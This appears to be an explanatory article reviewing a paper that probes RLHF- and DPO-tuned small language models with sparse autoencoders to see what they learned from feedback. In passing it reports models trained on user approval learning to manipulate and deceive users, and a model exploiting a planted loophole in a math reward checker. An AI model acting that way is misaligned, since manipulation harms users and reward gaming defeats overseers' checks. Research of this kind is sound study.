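# Interpreting what language models learn from human feedback with sparse autoencoders (Marks et al.)

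## The question, the paper and its experimental setup

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of fine-tuning a language model toward outputs that people rate highly. Developers first train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. The resulting base model writes fluently, but nothing in that training favors a helpful answer over a rude or dangerous one. So the developers collect human judgments, usually by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. In the classic version of RLHF, they train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts those judgments. Then they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

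Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, with both measured against the probabilities the model gave them before fine-tuning. Many researchers count DPO as a form of RLHF.

### Where a preference can get lost

A language model learns what people want through several steps, and information can be lost at each. First, the feedback is an imperfect record of what people want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user approval and found that they reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to obtain it. Second, the reward model has to generalize from a limited set of comparisons and can score unfamiliar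 text in ways that no annotator would endorse. Third, what the language model represents internally after being trained on the reward can differ from the reward itself.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this last gap in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They sometimes describe it more broadly as divergence from "human preferences", but they only ever compare against the feedback used in training. If that feedback were itself a poor guide to what people want, their method would not reveal it.

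A fine-tuned model can earn a high reward without having learned what the reward was meant to teach, because different rules can earn the same reward. Suppose developers reward a model for positive words in film reviews. One model might acquire something like a graded scale of sentiment, on which "marvelous" stands above "fine". Another might acquire a dozen stock phrases of praise for actors and directors. Both would do well in training, but they would respond differently to a word outside the stock phrases or a text that has nothing to do with films. The second outcome is usually called goal misgeneralization. It can also be called reward misgeneralization, since the problem is what the model has learned from its reward. Marks and colleagues call it "divergence", and they worry that its consequences could grow with a model's capabilities, from the manipulation of users' preferences to catastrophe.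 They therefore look beyond the model's outputs and examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text.

### Learned feedback patterns

The paper's central term is the learned feedback pattern. A fine-tuned model with parameters $\theta$ has activations $H(X, \theta)$ on an input $X$. Marks and colleagues define the model's learned feedback patterns as "the differences in H(X, θ) caused by training θ" that make its outputs perform better under the fine-tuning loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways that do not improve the reward, and the definition excludes those changes.

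A pattern that meets the second condition, by improving performance, cannot be entirely wrong about the feedback, but it can still be wrong in places, and so the condition does not rule out the failure that the authors are looking for. Their example is the word "precious". The fine-tuning data label it as positive, but a probe (a simple model trained to read information off the activations) predicts a negative sentiment for it. A model could get a good average reward and still give "precious" a negative value. The example assumes that the probe reads the activations correctly. If it does not, the mistake is the probe's, and the model may have learned the word correctly.

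The main experiments also don't fully match the definition of a learned feedback pattern, which is a difference between a network before and after fine-tuning. The probes take their inputs only from the fine-tuned model, and the base model is used mainly to choose which layers to study. A model can already tell positive words from negative ones to some extent before fine-tuning, so a signal in the fine-tuned activations may not have come from fine-tuning.

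### How the paper changed

The paper went through several versions, and its title and claimed finding both changed. The first version appeared in October 2023 as *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, with Luke Marks as first author. (The project is unconnected to Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher.) The authors studied the "learned reward model" inside a fine-tuned network by comparing features from the base model with features from the fine-tuned one.

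In February 2024 Marks and colleagues retitled the paper *Beyond Training Objectives* and replaced that comparison with the probes. Clement Neo joined the authors and Luna Mendez left. They now studied the "implicit reward model", which they located in the parameter changes from fine-tuning. They concluded that they could recover significant information about the reward, and added that the measurement "can be highly sensitive to the performance of the tools involved".

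The version presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024 has the current title, uses the term "learned feedback patterns" and lists David Krueger as an author. It also adds the DPO experiments. Its conclusion still reports recovering significant information, now about the preferences behind the feedback, but omits the earlier sentence about sensitivity to the tools. The authors posted a further revision to arXiv in September 2025.

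Dropping "implicit reward model" was sensible, because the phrase already has a different, established meaning. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, use it for a score computed from any language model's output probabilities, which measures how much more likely a response is under the tuned model than under a reference model. DPO optimizes this reward implicitly. Calculating it doesn't require examining the model's activations.

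### A reward made from a word list

The main experiment uses a reward simple enough to write out in full. The task is to continue the opening of a film review from the IMDb dataset, and positive continuations earn more. The reward comes from VADER, a published list of words that human annotators rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings averaged for each word. Writing $V(w)$ for the score of a word $w$, the reward for a text $s$ made up of the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

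$$R(s) = \max\left(-10,\; \min\left(10,\; \frac{V(w_1) + \dots + V(w_n)}{5}\right)\right)$$

In the sentence "I loved the great cast but the ending was bad," VADER gives "loved" 2.9, "great" 3.1 and "bad" −2.5, and the other words add nothing. The sum is 3.5, and dividing it by 5 gives a reward of 0.7. If the ending had been "marvelous" (2.9), the sum would be 8.9 and the reward 1.78. The maximum and minimum in the formula keep the reward between −10 and 10. A text would need seventeen uses of "great" to reach the upper limit. Marks et al. added the limits because training collapsed without them.

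The formula is a crude measure of sentiment. It ignores context, so "bad" lowers the score by half a point even in "not bad". It adds up the word scores instead of averaging them, so a long text with many mildly positive words can score higher than a short, very positive one. It also counts the opening of the review, which the model did not write.

The reward's crudeness is mostly an advantage for this question. The annotators' table of word scores is itself the reward, so there is no learned reward model that might have misrepresented their judgments. The table also shows exactly what a perfect learner would have picked up for each word, so Marks et al. can compare it with what a probe finds in the model. The drawback is that a list of word scores is very different from the preferences that developers use RLHF to instill.

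### Fine-tuning the models

Marks and colleagues trained three models on this reward: Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, all open models from the research group EleutherAI. The numbers give their approximate size in millions of parameters, which was tiny even in 2024. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice in classic RLHF. PPO has the model write completions, scores them, and estimates for each token an advantage $A$, meaning how much better things went after that token than one would have expected. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less so. To keep any one update from going too far, PPO maximizes the expected value of

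$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and the clip function holds $\rho$ within $\epsilon$ of 1. Once $\rho$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ in the profitable direction, pushing it further gains nothing.

A separate penalty, applied throughout the run with a weight of 0.5, grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model. Without such a penalty, the model could earn a high reward by writing "great great great".

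The February 2024 version reports how well the training worked, as the average reward over 1,000 completions of 30-token openings from reviews in the test portion of IMDb:

| Model | Base model | After PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.26 | 2.07 | 1.81 |
| Pythia-160m | −0.27 | 1.95 | 2.22 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.75 |

An average of 2 corresponds to a surplus of about ten points on the VADER scale, or three to four words as strong as "great". All three models changed in the intended direction, but GPT-Neo-125m changed much less than the others. Where the later results show that a probe found little trace of the reward in GPT-Neo-125m, this smaller change is one possible reason.

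Two further tasks, both using DPO, are closer to ordinary practice. One trains models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which the preferred response of each pair is the more helpful and harmless. The other uses the toxic-dpo dataset, in which the preferred response is the more toxic. Training toward toxicity is a useful check because a method that identifies what feedback rewards should do so whether the feedback favors harmless or toxic responses. The models are the same three as before, plus Gemma-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The "it" stands for instruction-tuned. Google had already fine-tuned this model to behave as an assistant, so even before DPO it is not strictly a base model.

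Each DPO run lasted 5,000 steps, which took about six hours on one GPU. The feedback here carries less information than VADER does, because each pair shows which response is better but not by how much. A probe therefore has no scale of scores to recover. Marks et al. report no before-and-after measure of the DPO models' behavior like the one in the table above.

### Choosing the layers

All these models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the information at each token separately. Marks and colleagues studied only the MLPs in five layers of each model. They chose the layers whose parameters moved the greatest distance during fine-tuning, which were mostly the deeper ones, because they expected these to contain most of what the model had learned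 about the feedback.

Selecting five layers leaves out only one of the six in Pythia-70m, but seven of the twelve in Pythia-160m. Choosing layers by how much their parameters changed is a reasonable way to limit the work, but the definition concerns activations. A layer's activations can change considerably even if its own parameters don't, because the layers before it now pass on different inputs.

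### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

After choosing which activations to study, the authors still had to interpret them. This is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, such as praise and film titles. The leading explanation is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If a network assigns one such direction to each concept, it can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. The interference stays low as long as few of the concepts come up in the same text.

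A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo this. It takes in a vector of activations $X$, converts it into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original from those few features:

$$\hat{X} = W_D\left(\text{ReLU}(W_E X + b_E)\right)$$

The encoder $W_E$ and the bias $b_E$ compute a strength for each feature, and the function ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder $W_D$ holds one direction in activation space per feature, which together make up the dictionary. The output $\hat{X}$ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes a loss with two terms, averaged over the sampled activations:

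$$L = \|X - \hat{X}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\text{ReLU}(W_E X + b_E)\|_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to keep few features active. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When Marks et al. made it too small, the number of active features rose sharply and the features stopped being interpretable. They settled on 0.001, except for GPT-Neo-125m, where they used 0.0015.

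Marks and colleagues call $\hat{X}$ a "condensed representation" of the activations. It is condensed only in the sense that it is built from a small number of dictionary features. The term can mislead because $\hat{X}$ has as many entries as $X$.

They trained two autoencoders for each chosen layer, one with as many features as the activations have dimensions and one with twice as many. The sizes are 512 and 1,024 for Pythia-70m, and 768 and 1,536 for Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m. They used two because an autoencoder's features depend on its size, so a feature that appears in both is more likely to be a real property of the model. They rely on this when they ask GPT-4 to describe features. The probes, however, take their inputs only from the smaller autoencoder, which is an odd choice. Superposition means that a network has more concepts than dimensions, so an autoencoder with one feature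 per dimension cannot have a feature for each concept. The February 2024 appendix describes the autoencoder's hidden layer as larger than its input, which is true only of the larger autoencoder.

Marks et al. trained each autoencoder on 75,000 examples and used the same weights, transposed, for the encoder and decoder. In a small test on the two Pythia models, this gave slightly better reconstruction and sparsity than separate weights. Toward the end of the project, they also trained autoencoders on the lowest layers of these models and compared them with those for the layers that had changed most. The normalized reconstruction error was 0.023 in the lowest layers of Pythia-160m and 0.053 in the most changed ones; for Pythia-70m it was 0.021 and 0.036. The autoencoders therefore reconstruct activations less accurately in the layers where Marks et al. expect the learned feedback to be.

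## What the probes on model activations found

If a linear probe can predict a property of a text from a network's activations, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. But the network may not use the information, and a given stage of training may not have put it there. This matters because Marks and colleagues treat their probes' predictions as a measure of what fine-tuning taught a model about its reward.

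### Labels from contrastive triples

Marks et al. built the probe's labels partly from the model's own activations, using contrastive triples. Each triple contains three versions of a text, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". Training a probe to predict VADER scores directly would be simpler, but its labels would then come from VADER's word list, and the probe is meant to show what the model learned from that list.

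The February 2024 version by Marks and colleagues describes the procedure in the most detail. Its VADER correlations are identical to those in the NeurIPS version, so both presumably used the same procedure. The authors took random IMDb reviews and cut each one off at the first word that VADER lists as positive. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo replace that word with a negative one and a neutral one, which produced 6,602 triples.

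Marks et al. then run each version of the text through the fine-tuned model and record the MLP activations at the final word in the five chosen layers. They pass each layer's activations through its autoencoder and join the five outputs into one list, which has 2,560 numbers for Pythia-70m and 3,840 for the other two models. The activation delta of "great" is the distance between its list and the list for "okay", added up over the layers. The delta of "awful" is the negative of its distance from "okay".

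Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that there is only one layer and the lists have two numbers each: (1, 1) for "okay", (4, 5) for "great" and (7, 9) for "awful". Then

$$\Delta_{\text{great}} = +\sqrt{(4-1)^2 + (5-1)^2} = 5, \qquad \Delta_{\text{awful}} = -\sqrt{(7-1)^2 + (9-1)^2} = -10$$

The sizes of the labels, 5 and 10, come from the model, but their signs come from the dataset, which marks "great" as positive and "awful" as negative. In this invented case, "awful" lies in the same direction from "okay" as "great" does, but twice as far away. The model might be treating "awful" as an extreme form of "great", which would badly misrepresent the reward, and "awful" would still get the label −10.

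The February version acknowledged a problem of this kind, which it called "possible contamination from the RLHF reward model". If a fine-tuned model represented supposedly positive texts as negative, the probe's training labels would be wrong. The authors thought they had mostly avoided this by choosing strongly positive and negative words, but conceded that this choice skews the training data toward extremes and that the probe might not generalize to subtler cases. The limitations section of the NeurIPS paper omits the caveat, although the labels still get their signs in the same way. The omission is serious because the method assumes that the model agrees with the reward about which words are good and which are bad, and that agreement is much of what the probe is supposed to test.

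Distances also reflect other differences between words, such as how common they are. The authors argue that these differences vary from triple to triple, so over a large and varied dataset only sentiment fits the labels. This argument works fairly well for the sign but less well for the size, since a rare word could lie far from "okay" simply because it is rare, and the distance alone can't be used to distinguish this from strong sentiment.

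In the last step, Marks et al. train a linear regression to predict the delta from the activations of "great" or "awful", without those of the neutral version. They rescale the deltas to VADER's range of −4 to 4 (in the example, 5 and −10 would become 2 and −4 if 10 were the largest distance in the data). When a word appears in several texts, they average its scores. This produces a reconstructed word list that they can compare with the original.

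### How well the probes recovered the word list

Marks and colleagues compared the two lists using Kendall's tau and sign accuracy. Kendall's tau measures how closely the probe's ranking of words matches VADER's. It is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Sign accuracy is the share of words that the probe places on the correct side of zero.

| Model | Tau, all words | Tau, negative words only | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
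|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 (p = 0.26) | 0.02 (p = 0.73) | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 (p = 0.014) | 0.104 (p = 0.081) | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 (p = 0.48) | 0.097 (p = 0.078) | 76.4% | 84.2% |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two rankings were unrelated. The baseline, an untrained regression with random weights, had a tau of −0.037 (p = 0.55).

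Marks et al. call the Pythia-160m result "strongly significant", but the correlation is weak. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.093 means that the probe puts about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 52% for Pythia-70m and 51% for GPT-Neo-125m. The p-value also overstates the evidence, because they tested three models and singled out the one that passed. Multiplying it by three, a standard correction, gives 0.042. Among negative words alone, no model's correlation is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, though the February version of the paper described two of the three as significant.

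The sign accuracies look much better. The authors take them as evidence that the probes have found the right signal and struggle only with its fine gradations. Their sample of predictions for GPT-Neo-125m fits that description:

| Word | Predicted | VADER |
|---|---|---|
| loved | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| great | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| beautifully | 0.64 | 2.7 |
| precious | −0.81 | 2.7 |
| weak | −2.2 | −1.9 |
| dreadful | −2.6 | −1.9 |
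| bad | −2.29 | −2.5 |

Nearly every word is on the correct side of zero, but the words on each side are poorly ordered. For example, "great" is well below "loved" when it should be above it.

### Numbers that do not fit together

The two measures are very hard to reconcile, though the paper does not compare them. For Pythia-160m, suppose that both measures come from the same words, half positive and half negative, and pick one word of each kind at random. The probe gets both signs right with probability 0.824 × 0.906, or about 0.75, in which case it must also rank the words correctly. It gets both signs wrong with probability 0.176 × 0.094, or about 0.02, and then it ranks them the wrong way round. Otherwise it gives both words the same sign, and their order is roughly a coin toss.

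These mixed pairs therefore have a tau of about 0.73. They make up half of all pairs, so the overall tau should be about 0.37 even if the probe ranked words of the same sign at random, but the reported value is 0.093. The same calculation gives 0.37 for Pythia-70m and 0.30 for GPT-Neo-125m, where the reported values are 0.042 and 0.023.

The p-values suggest that the words were not mostly of one sign. If they come from the usual two-sided test, the Pythia-160m figures imply roughly 310 words, about 125 of them negative, and the expected tau for that mix is still about 0.35.

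Two other details suggest the same thing. For GPT-Neo-125m, the tau among negative words (0.097) is higher than the tau among all words (0.023). It should be lower, because the probe usually tells positive words from negative ones, which makes it easier to rank the full set. The paper also lists thirty words with their predicted scores for this model. The probe gets 28 of the signs right, and the tau for these words is about 0.5. The paper describes them as random samples, which is hard to believe because the list contains "friend" and "foe", "won" and "lost", and "good", "better" and "best". But even for a selected list, a tau of 0.5 would be surprising if the true figure for all words were 0.023.

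The authors may have computed the two measures on different words or from different runs, or one measure may contain a mistake. The README in the project's code repository, Apart Research's *Interpreting Reward Models*, describes the training scripts but not how the authors calculated either measure. If the taus are wrong and the sign accuracies are right, the probes recovered the word list much better than the paper claims, mainly by separating good words from bad. Until someone recomputes the taus, they are poor evidence either that the models diverged from their reward or that Pythia-160m learned it better than the others.

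### Is the model wrong, or the probe?

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak correlations. Estimating a reward for each word is difficult, their training data was highly imbalanced, and a linear regression on five MLP layers may miss a graded scale even if the model has one. They also suggest the models may never have learned the fine gradations. In the February version, they added that Pythia-70m might be too small to learn the reward, or that a poor autoencoder or a failed regression might be interfering with the measurement.

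Some of these explanations attribute a low tau to the model and others to the probe. A low tau is evidence of reward misgeneralization if the model failed to learn the gradations, but it isn't evidence about the model if the probe failed to read them.

The authors' best evidence for the first reading is a plot for Pythia-160m, in which the probe is more accurate for words that the fine-tuned model generates more often. A plausible reason is that PPO adjusts the probabilities of words the model actually writes, so a word it seldom writes gets little direct training. But the plot also fits the other reading, because common words appear more often in the film reviews used to train the probe, which gives it more examples of those words to learn from.

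The negative score for "precious" has the same weakness. It comes from the GPT-Neo-125m probe, which gives negative scores to almost a quarter of all positive words. It seems more likely that the probe often makes mistakes than that fine-tuning left the model with the wrong values for so many words while still raising its average reward. A direct check would be to compare how often the fine-tuned and base models write "precious" in the same contexts, since a model that had learned a negative value for the word should avoid it. The paper reports no such test for single words.

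### Near-perfect probes for helpfulness and toxicity

The results for the DPO models look far stronger. Here the probe only has to say whether the activations come from a positive or a negative text, and a logistic regression does this almost without error on test data:

| Model | Trained to be helpful and harmless | Trained to be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 99.92% | 99.88% |
| Pythia-160m | 100.00% | 99.90% |
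| GPT-Neo-125m | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 99.97% | 99.88% |

Marks and colleagues conclude that their probes can learn what the models took from the feedback, but the way they built the texts suggests a simpler explanation. They had Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, grade entries from the test portion of HH-RLHF for toxicity, danger and bias on a scale from 1 to 5, then rewrite them to be positive, neutral or negative according to the grade. For the toxicity task, they used the same source but swapped the labels, so that the toxic text became the positive one. They then labeled each text using activation deltas averaged over all its tokens, and again took the signs of the deltas from the dataset.

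In both tasks, the probe separates toxic texts from harmless ones. Swapping the labels doesn't change the test, because a logistic regression can reverse the signs of its weights and make the same distinctions with the same accuracy. Training models toward toxicity should have been a valuable check, since a method that reads learned feedback should detect that these models were rewarded for the opposite behavior. But the probe's training labels already specify which texts count as positive in each case, so it would do well even if DPO had changed nothing.

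The scores fit this explanation, since each model's scores on the two tasks differ by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Finding information about toxicity in activations is also unsurprising, since the *aligned probing* framework uses linear probes on a language model's internal representations to predict, among other things, how toxic an input text is.

Marks et al. also report that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the GPT-Neo-125m probe's inputs, and that the two classes differ mainly along it. This structure does make accurate classification possible, as they say, but such a large difference could come from something superficial in the texts, such as their style or length. A classifier given only the words would show how much of the task can be done from the text alone, but the paper doesn't include one.

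The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment on another kind of reward. The experimenter trained a half-billion-parameter model on synthetic math problems with a loophole planted in the reward checker. Linear probes detected the model's use of the loophole almost perfectly on held-out data, but they added almost nothing, because the model exploited the loophole just by copying a value from the prompt, which anyone could spot by reading the answer.

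### The missing comparison with the base model

A learned feedback pattern is a change caused by fine-tuning, so the obvious control is to train the same probe on the base model, with the same triples, and measure how much worse it does. Marks and colleagues report no such control for any task. Their untrained regression shows only that a probe with random weights does not reproduce the VADER ranking by chance. That probe still uses the fine-tuned model's activations, so it can't show whether the information came from fine-tuning or was already in the base model.

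A probe could probably get most of VADER's signs right from a base model's activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied models trained only to predict text, including several from the Pythia family. They found that a single direction in activation space captures much of the difference between positive and negative sentiment, and that intervening on this direction changes how the models handle sentiment. The probe could even succeed without a general representation of sentiment. The activations at "great" also carry information about which word it is, and a regression with thousands of inputs could learn a few hundred words one by one. Marks et al. don't report keeping any words out of the VADER probe's training data to rule this out.

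In April 2024, Amir Abdullah, one of the lead authors, opened a request in the Apart Research repository to support training probes on the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations, which would match the definition much better. The NeurIPS paper does not include such a probe.

### Features or reconstructions?

The paper is unclear about whether the probe's input is the autoencoder's feature strengths or its reconstruction. The formulas suggest the reconstruction, since they use the autoencoder's output as the probe's input. But one caption in the NeurIPS version describes the input as "sparse autoencoder features", and the appendix to the February version also describes taking the activation of each feature. The input's length doesn't show which was used, because the smaller autoencoder has as many feature strengths as values in its reconstruction.

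If the probe reads feature strengths, each of its weights belongs to one feature, and one can see directly which features push a prediction up or down. If it reads the reconstruction, each weight belongs to one coordinate of the model's activations, which is no easier to interpret than before. One more step would recover the features. Write $f$ for the list of feature strengths and $w$ for the probe's weights. Since the reconstruction is $\hat{X} = W_D f$,

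$$w \cdot \hat{X} = (W_D^\top w) \cdot f$$

and the weight on each feature is the dot product of $w$ with that feature's direction. The paper does not report these weights. It looks instead at which features are active when the probe predicts strongly positive feedback, which shows that they occur together but not that the probe relies on them.

The autoencoder might also have made the probes less accurate, whichever input they used. Marks and colleagues concede that autoencoders can learn features that the model doesn't have, and say that training on raw activations would still support their main claims, but they give no results for such a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with probes on raw activations, using 113 classification datasets and deliberately difficult conditions such as scarce data and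 noisy labels. Probes on autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve results.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a more discouraging result the same year. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), they trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on raw activations still worked well on kinds of data not seen in training, but probes on small sets of autoencoder features did clearly worse. Probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions also did clearly worse, which suggests that the autoencoders had discarded some relevant information. The autoencoders of Marks and colleagues were much smaller and reconstructed activations least accurately in the layers that their probes used. Some of the weakness in the VADER results may therefore come from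 the autoencoders, and a probe on the raw activations of the same five layers would show how much.

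## What naming the features and switching them off found

The autoencoders were also meant to make the probes' findings easier to interpret. If an autoencoder's features correspond to concepts, researchers can name them, identify those relevant to the fine-tuning task, and check whether those features are active when the probe predicts a high reward. They can also switch the features off and see whether the model's reward falls. Marks and colleagues did all of this for the three models trained on the VADER reward.

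### Features that two dictionaries share

To find the features that a layer's two autoencoders had in common, the authors compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. For every feature $d$ in one dictionary $D$, they found the most similar feature $d'$ in the other dictionary $D'$. The average of these best matches is the mean max cosine similarity:

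$$\text{MMCS}(D, D') = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \max_{d' \in D'} \text{CosineSim}(d, d')$$

Suppose $D$ contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their closest counterparts in $D'$ are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best-match scores are 1 and 0.8, and their mean, 0.9, measures how well the dictionaries agree overall. Marks and colleagues chose individual features by ranking them by their own best-match scores and keeping the highest. In the February 2024 version of the paper, the ablation experiment used thirty features per layer, or 150 per model.

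The technique comes from Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who found in toy models in 2022 that features shared by dictionaries of different sizes tended to be the true ones. A close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions are almost at right angles. But the thirty highest-ranked features could still be poor matches, and the paper gives neither a minimum similarity nor the similarities of the features it kept.

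Later work suggests the matching was worth doing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Many features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder, but others were "orphans" whose best match was barely related. Smaller models and smaller autoencoders had a higher proportion of shared features, which is encouraging for Marks et al., who used small versions of both. The matching rule also seems sound. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same rule, and a stricter one-to-one matching selected almost exactly the same features.

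Agreement between dictionaries can be fairly high. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency, reached 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so the figure may not apply to the design Marks et al. used. They also found that more consistent dictionaries had more similar feature descriptions. Still, the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that when the same features appear in different dictionaries, "recurrence alone does not validate their meaning".

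### Descriptions and relevance labels

To find out what the features stood for, Marks et al. adapted a method that Bills et al. published in 2023. GPT-4 receives texts in which each token is rated from 0 to 10 for how active the feature is, and it writes a short description of what the feature responds to. In the original method, GPT-4 then predicts the activations from the description alone, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is the description's score. Marks et al. report no such scores for their features.

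GPT-4 next receives a description of the fine-tuning task, such as "training the model to generate completions with positive sentiment", and labels each feature as relevant to it or not. For this task, a feature for positive phrases would count as relevant, but one for characters in a foreign language would not. GPT-4 bases the label on its own description of the feature, so a mistake in the description carries over into the label. The paper does not report how many features GPT-4 labeled relevant.

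Two authors checked the descriptions in a small study. They built 40 questions from 193 randomly selected features of Pythia-70m. Each question showed the five texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the answer choices were GPT-4's description of that feature, three descriptions of other features, and "none of the above". One annotator picked the right description 67.5% of the time and the other 70%, and they agreed on 87.5% of the questions. They chose "none of the above" for 20% and 22.5% of the questions.

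Marks et al. give the chance rate as 25%, but with five options it is 20%. The annotators scored well above both figures, even allowing for a margin of error of about fifteen percentage points on 40 questions. The descriptions therefore contain information about the texts that activate a feature most. But a description can pass this test and still be too broad. For example, "opinions about movies" would fit the top five texts of a feature that responds only to harsh criticism of actors, and the annotators would not have seen the many opinions about movies that leave the feature inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends testing descriptions on such near misses. The study also did not check the relevance labels, which the two later experiments depend on.

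### Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning

Marks et al. (2023) used the descriptions to compare base and fine-tuned models directly. This comparison fits the definition of a learned feedback pattern better than the later probes do. For one comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-70m on a different reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They had GPT-4 describe the ten best-matched features in each of five layers. In the fine-tuned model, 21 of the 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, including eight of the ten in layer 4. In the base model, 13 of 50 concerned sentiment in film reviews.

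The difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence. If both models had the same underlying share of such features, a gap of eight or more would appear about one time in seven. The paper also describes the two categories in slightly different words, so the counts may not measure the same thing in both models. Because each model had its own autoencoders, some of the gap could also come from the variation between training runs that Paulo and Belrose found.

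Marks and colleagues reprint the list of 50 descriptions for the fine-tuned model in the NeurIPS appendix. Although fine-tuning rewarded positive sentiment, only one description mentions anything positive ("a positive critique of a film"), while three mention negative sentiment or criticism. Most of the rest concern film titles, names, the openings of reviews, or opinions of no particular kind. A model needs to recognize criticism to avoid it, so features for negative sentiment could be part of what it learned. But it would be hard to guess from this list alone whether fine-tuning rewarded positive or negative sentiment.

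Marks et al. warned against reading too much into the counts. They thought it very unlikely that a base model trained on general text would have 13 of 50 features specific to opinions about films. All of the texts they showed GPT-4 were film reviews, so a feature that responds to negative opinions about anything would look like a feature for negative opinions about films. This should inflate the counts for both models, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the descriptions an unreliable account of what either model represents.

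For the models trained on the VADER reward, Marks et al. calculated a utility score in 2023. They took the descriptions of the 30 best-matched features in each layer and added up the absolute VADER scores of the words that GPT-4 had used. A description containing "negative" or "criticism" raises the total, and one about names and titles does not. The score rose in all three models, including Pythia-410m, which does not appear in the later experiments:

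| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 58.1 | 90.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 43.4 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-410m | 58.5 | 80.6 |

Marks et al. considered the score a fairly primitive proxy for how well a model had learned the reward. Their 150 features might not be representative of the model, and counting descriptions ignores how strongly each feature is active. A model with a few strongly active sentiment features could have learned the reward better than one with many weakly active ones. They suggested weighting each description by its feature's average activation.

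The score also depends on GPT-4's choice of words, which can change while the feature stays the same. The score rose by 22 to 33 points, and the word "great" adds 3.1, so seven to eleven extra words that score as high, across 150 descriptions, would account for the increases. The consistent rise in three models is still mildly encouraging. Later versions of the paper omit the score.

### Do GPT-4 and the probe pick out the same features?

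After replacing this comparison with the probes, Marks and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to validate them. They ran the probe on new text and selected the inputs for which it predicted an activation delta above 3, close to the top of its range of −4 to 4. This is a demanding threshold. In the paper's list of thirty words for GPT-Neo-125m, only "won" scores that high. For these inputs, they measured how often the features that GPT-4 had labeled relevant were active, and compared this with the average for all features in the dictionary:

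| Model | Relevant features | Average feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 19.0% | 9.1% | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 19.7% | 4.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 13.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 |

The paper describes the relevant features as "between two and three times as likely" to be active, but the ratios in its table range from 2.1 to 4.8. This description understates the result for two of the three models.

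A larger ratio doesn't make the test much more informative, because the paper reports no figures for inputs that the probe scored low. Suppose a feature responds to opinions about films in general and is active on 19% of all reviews, favorable or not. GPT-4 would probably label it relevant, and it would be active on 19% of the high-scoring inputs, much more often than the average feature, even though it had no connection with positive feedback. To establish a connection, the paper would have to show that the relevant features are active more often on high-scoring inputs than on low-scoring ones.

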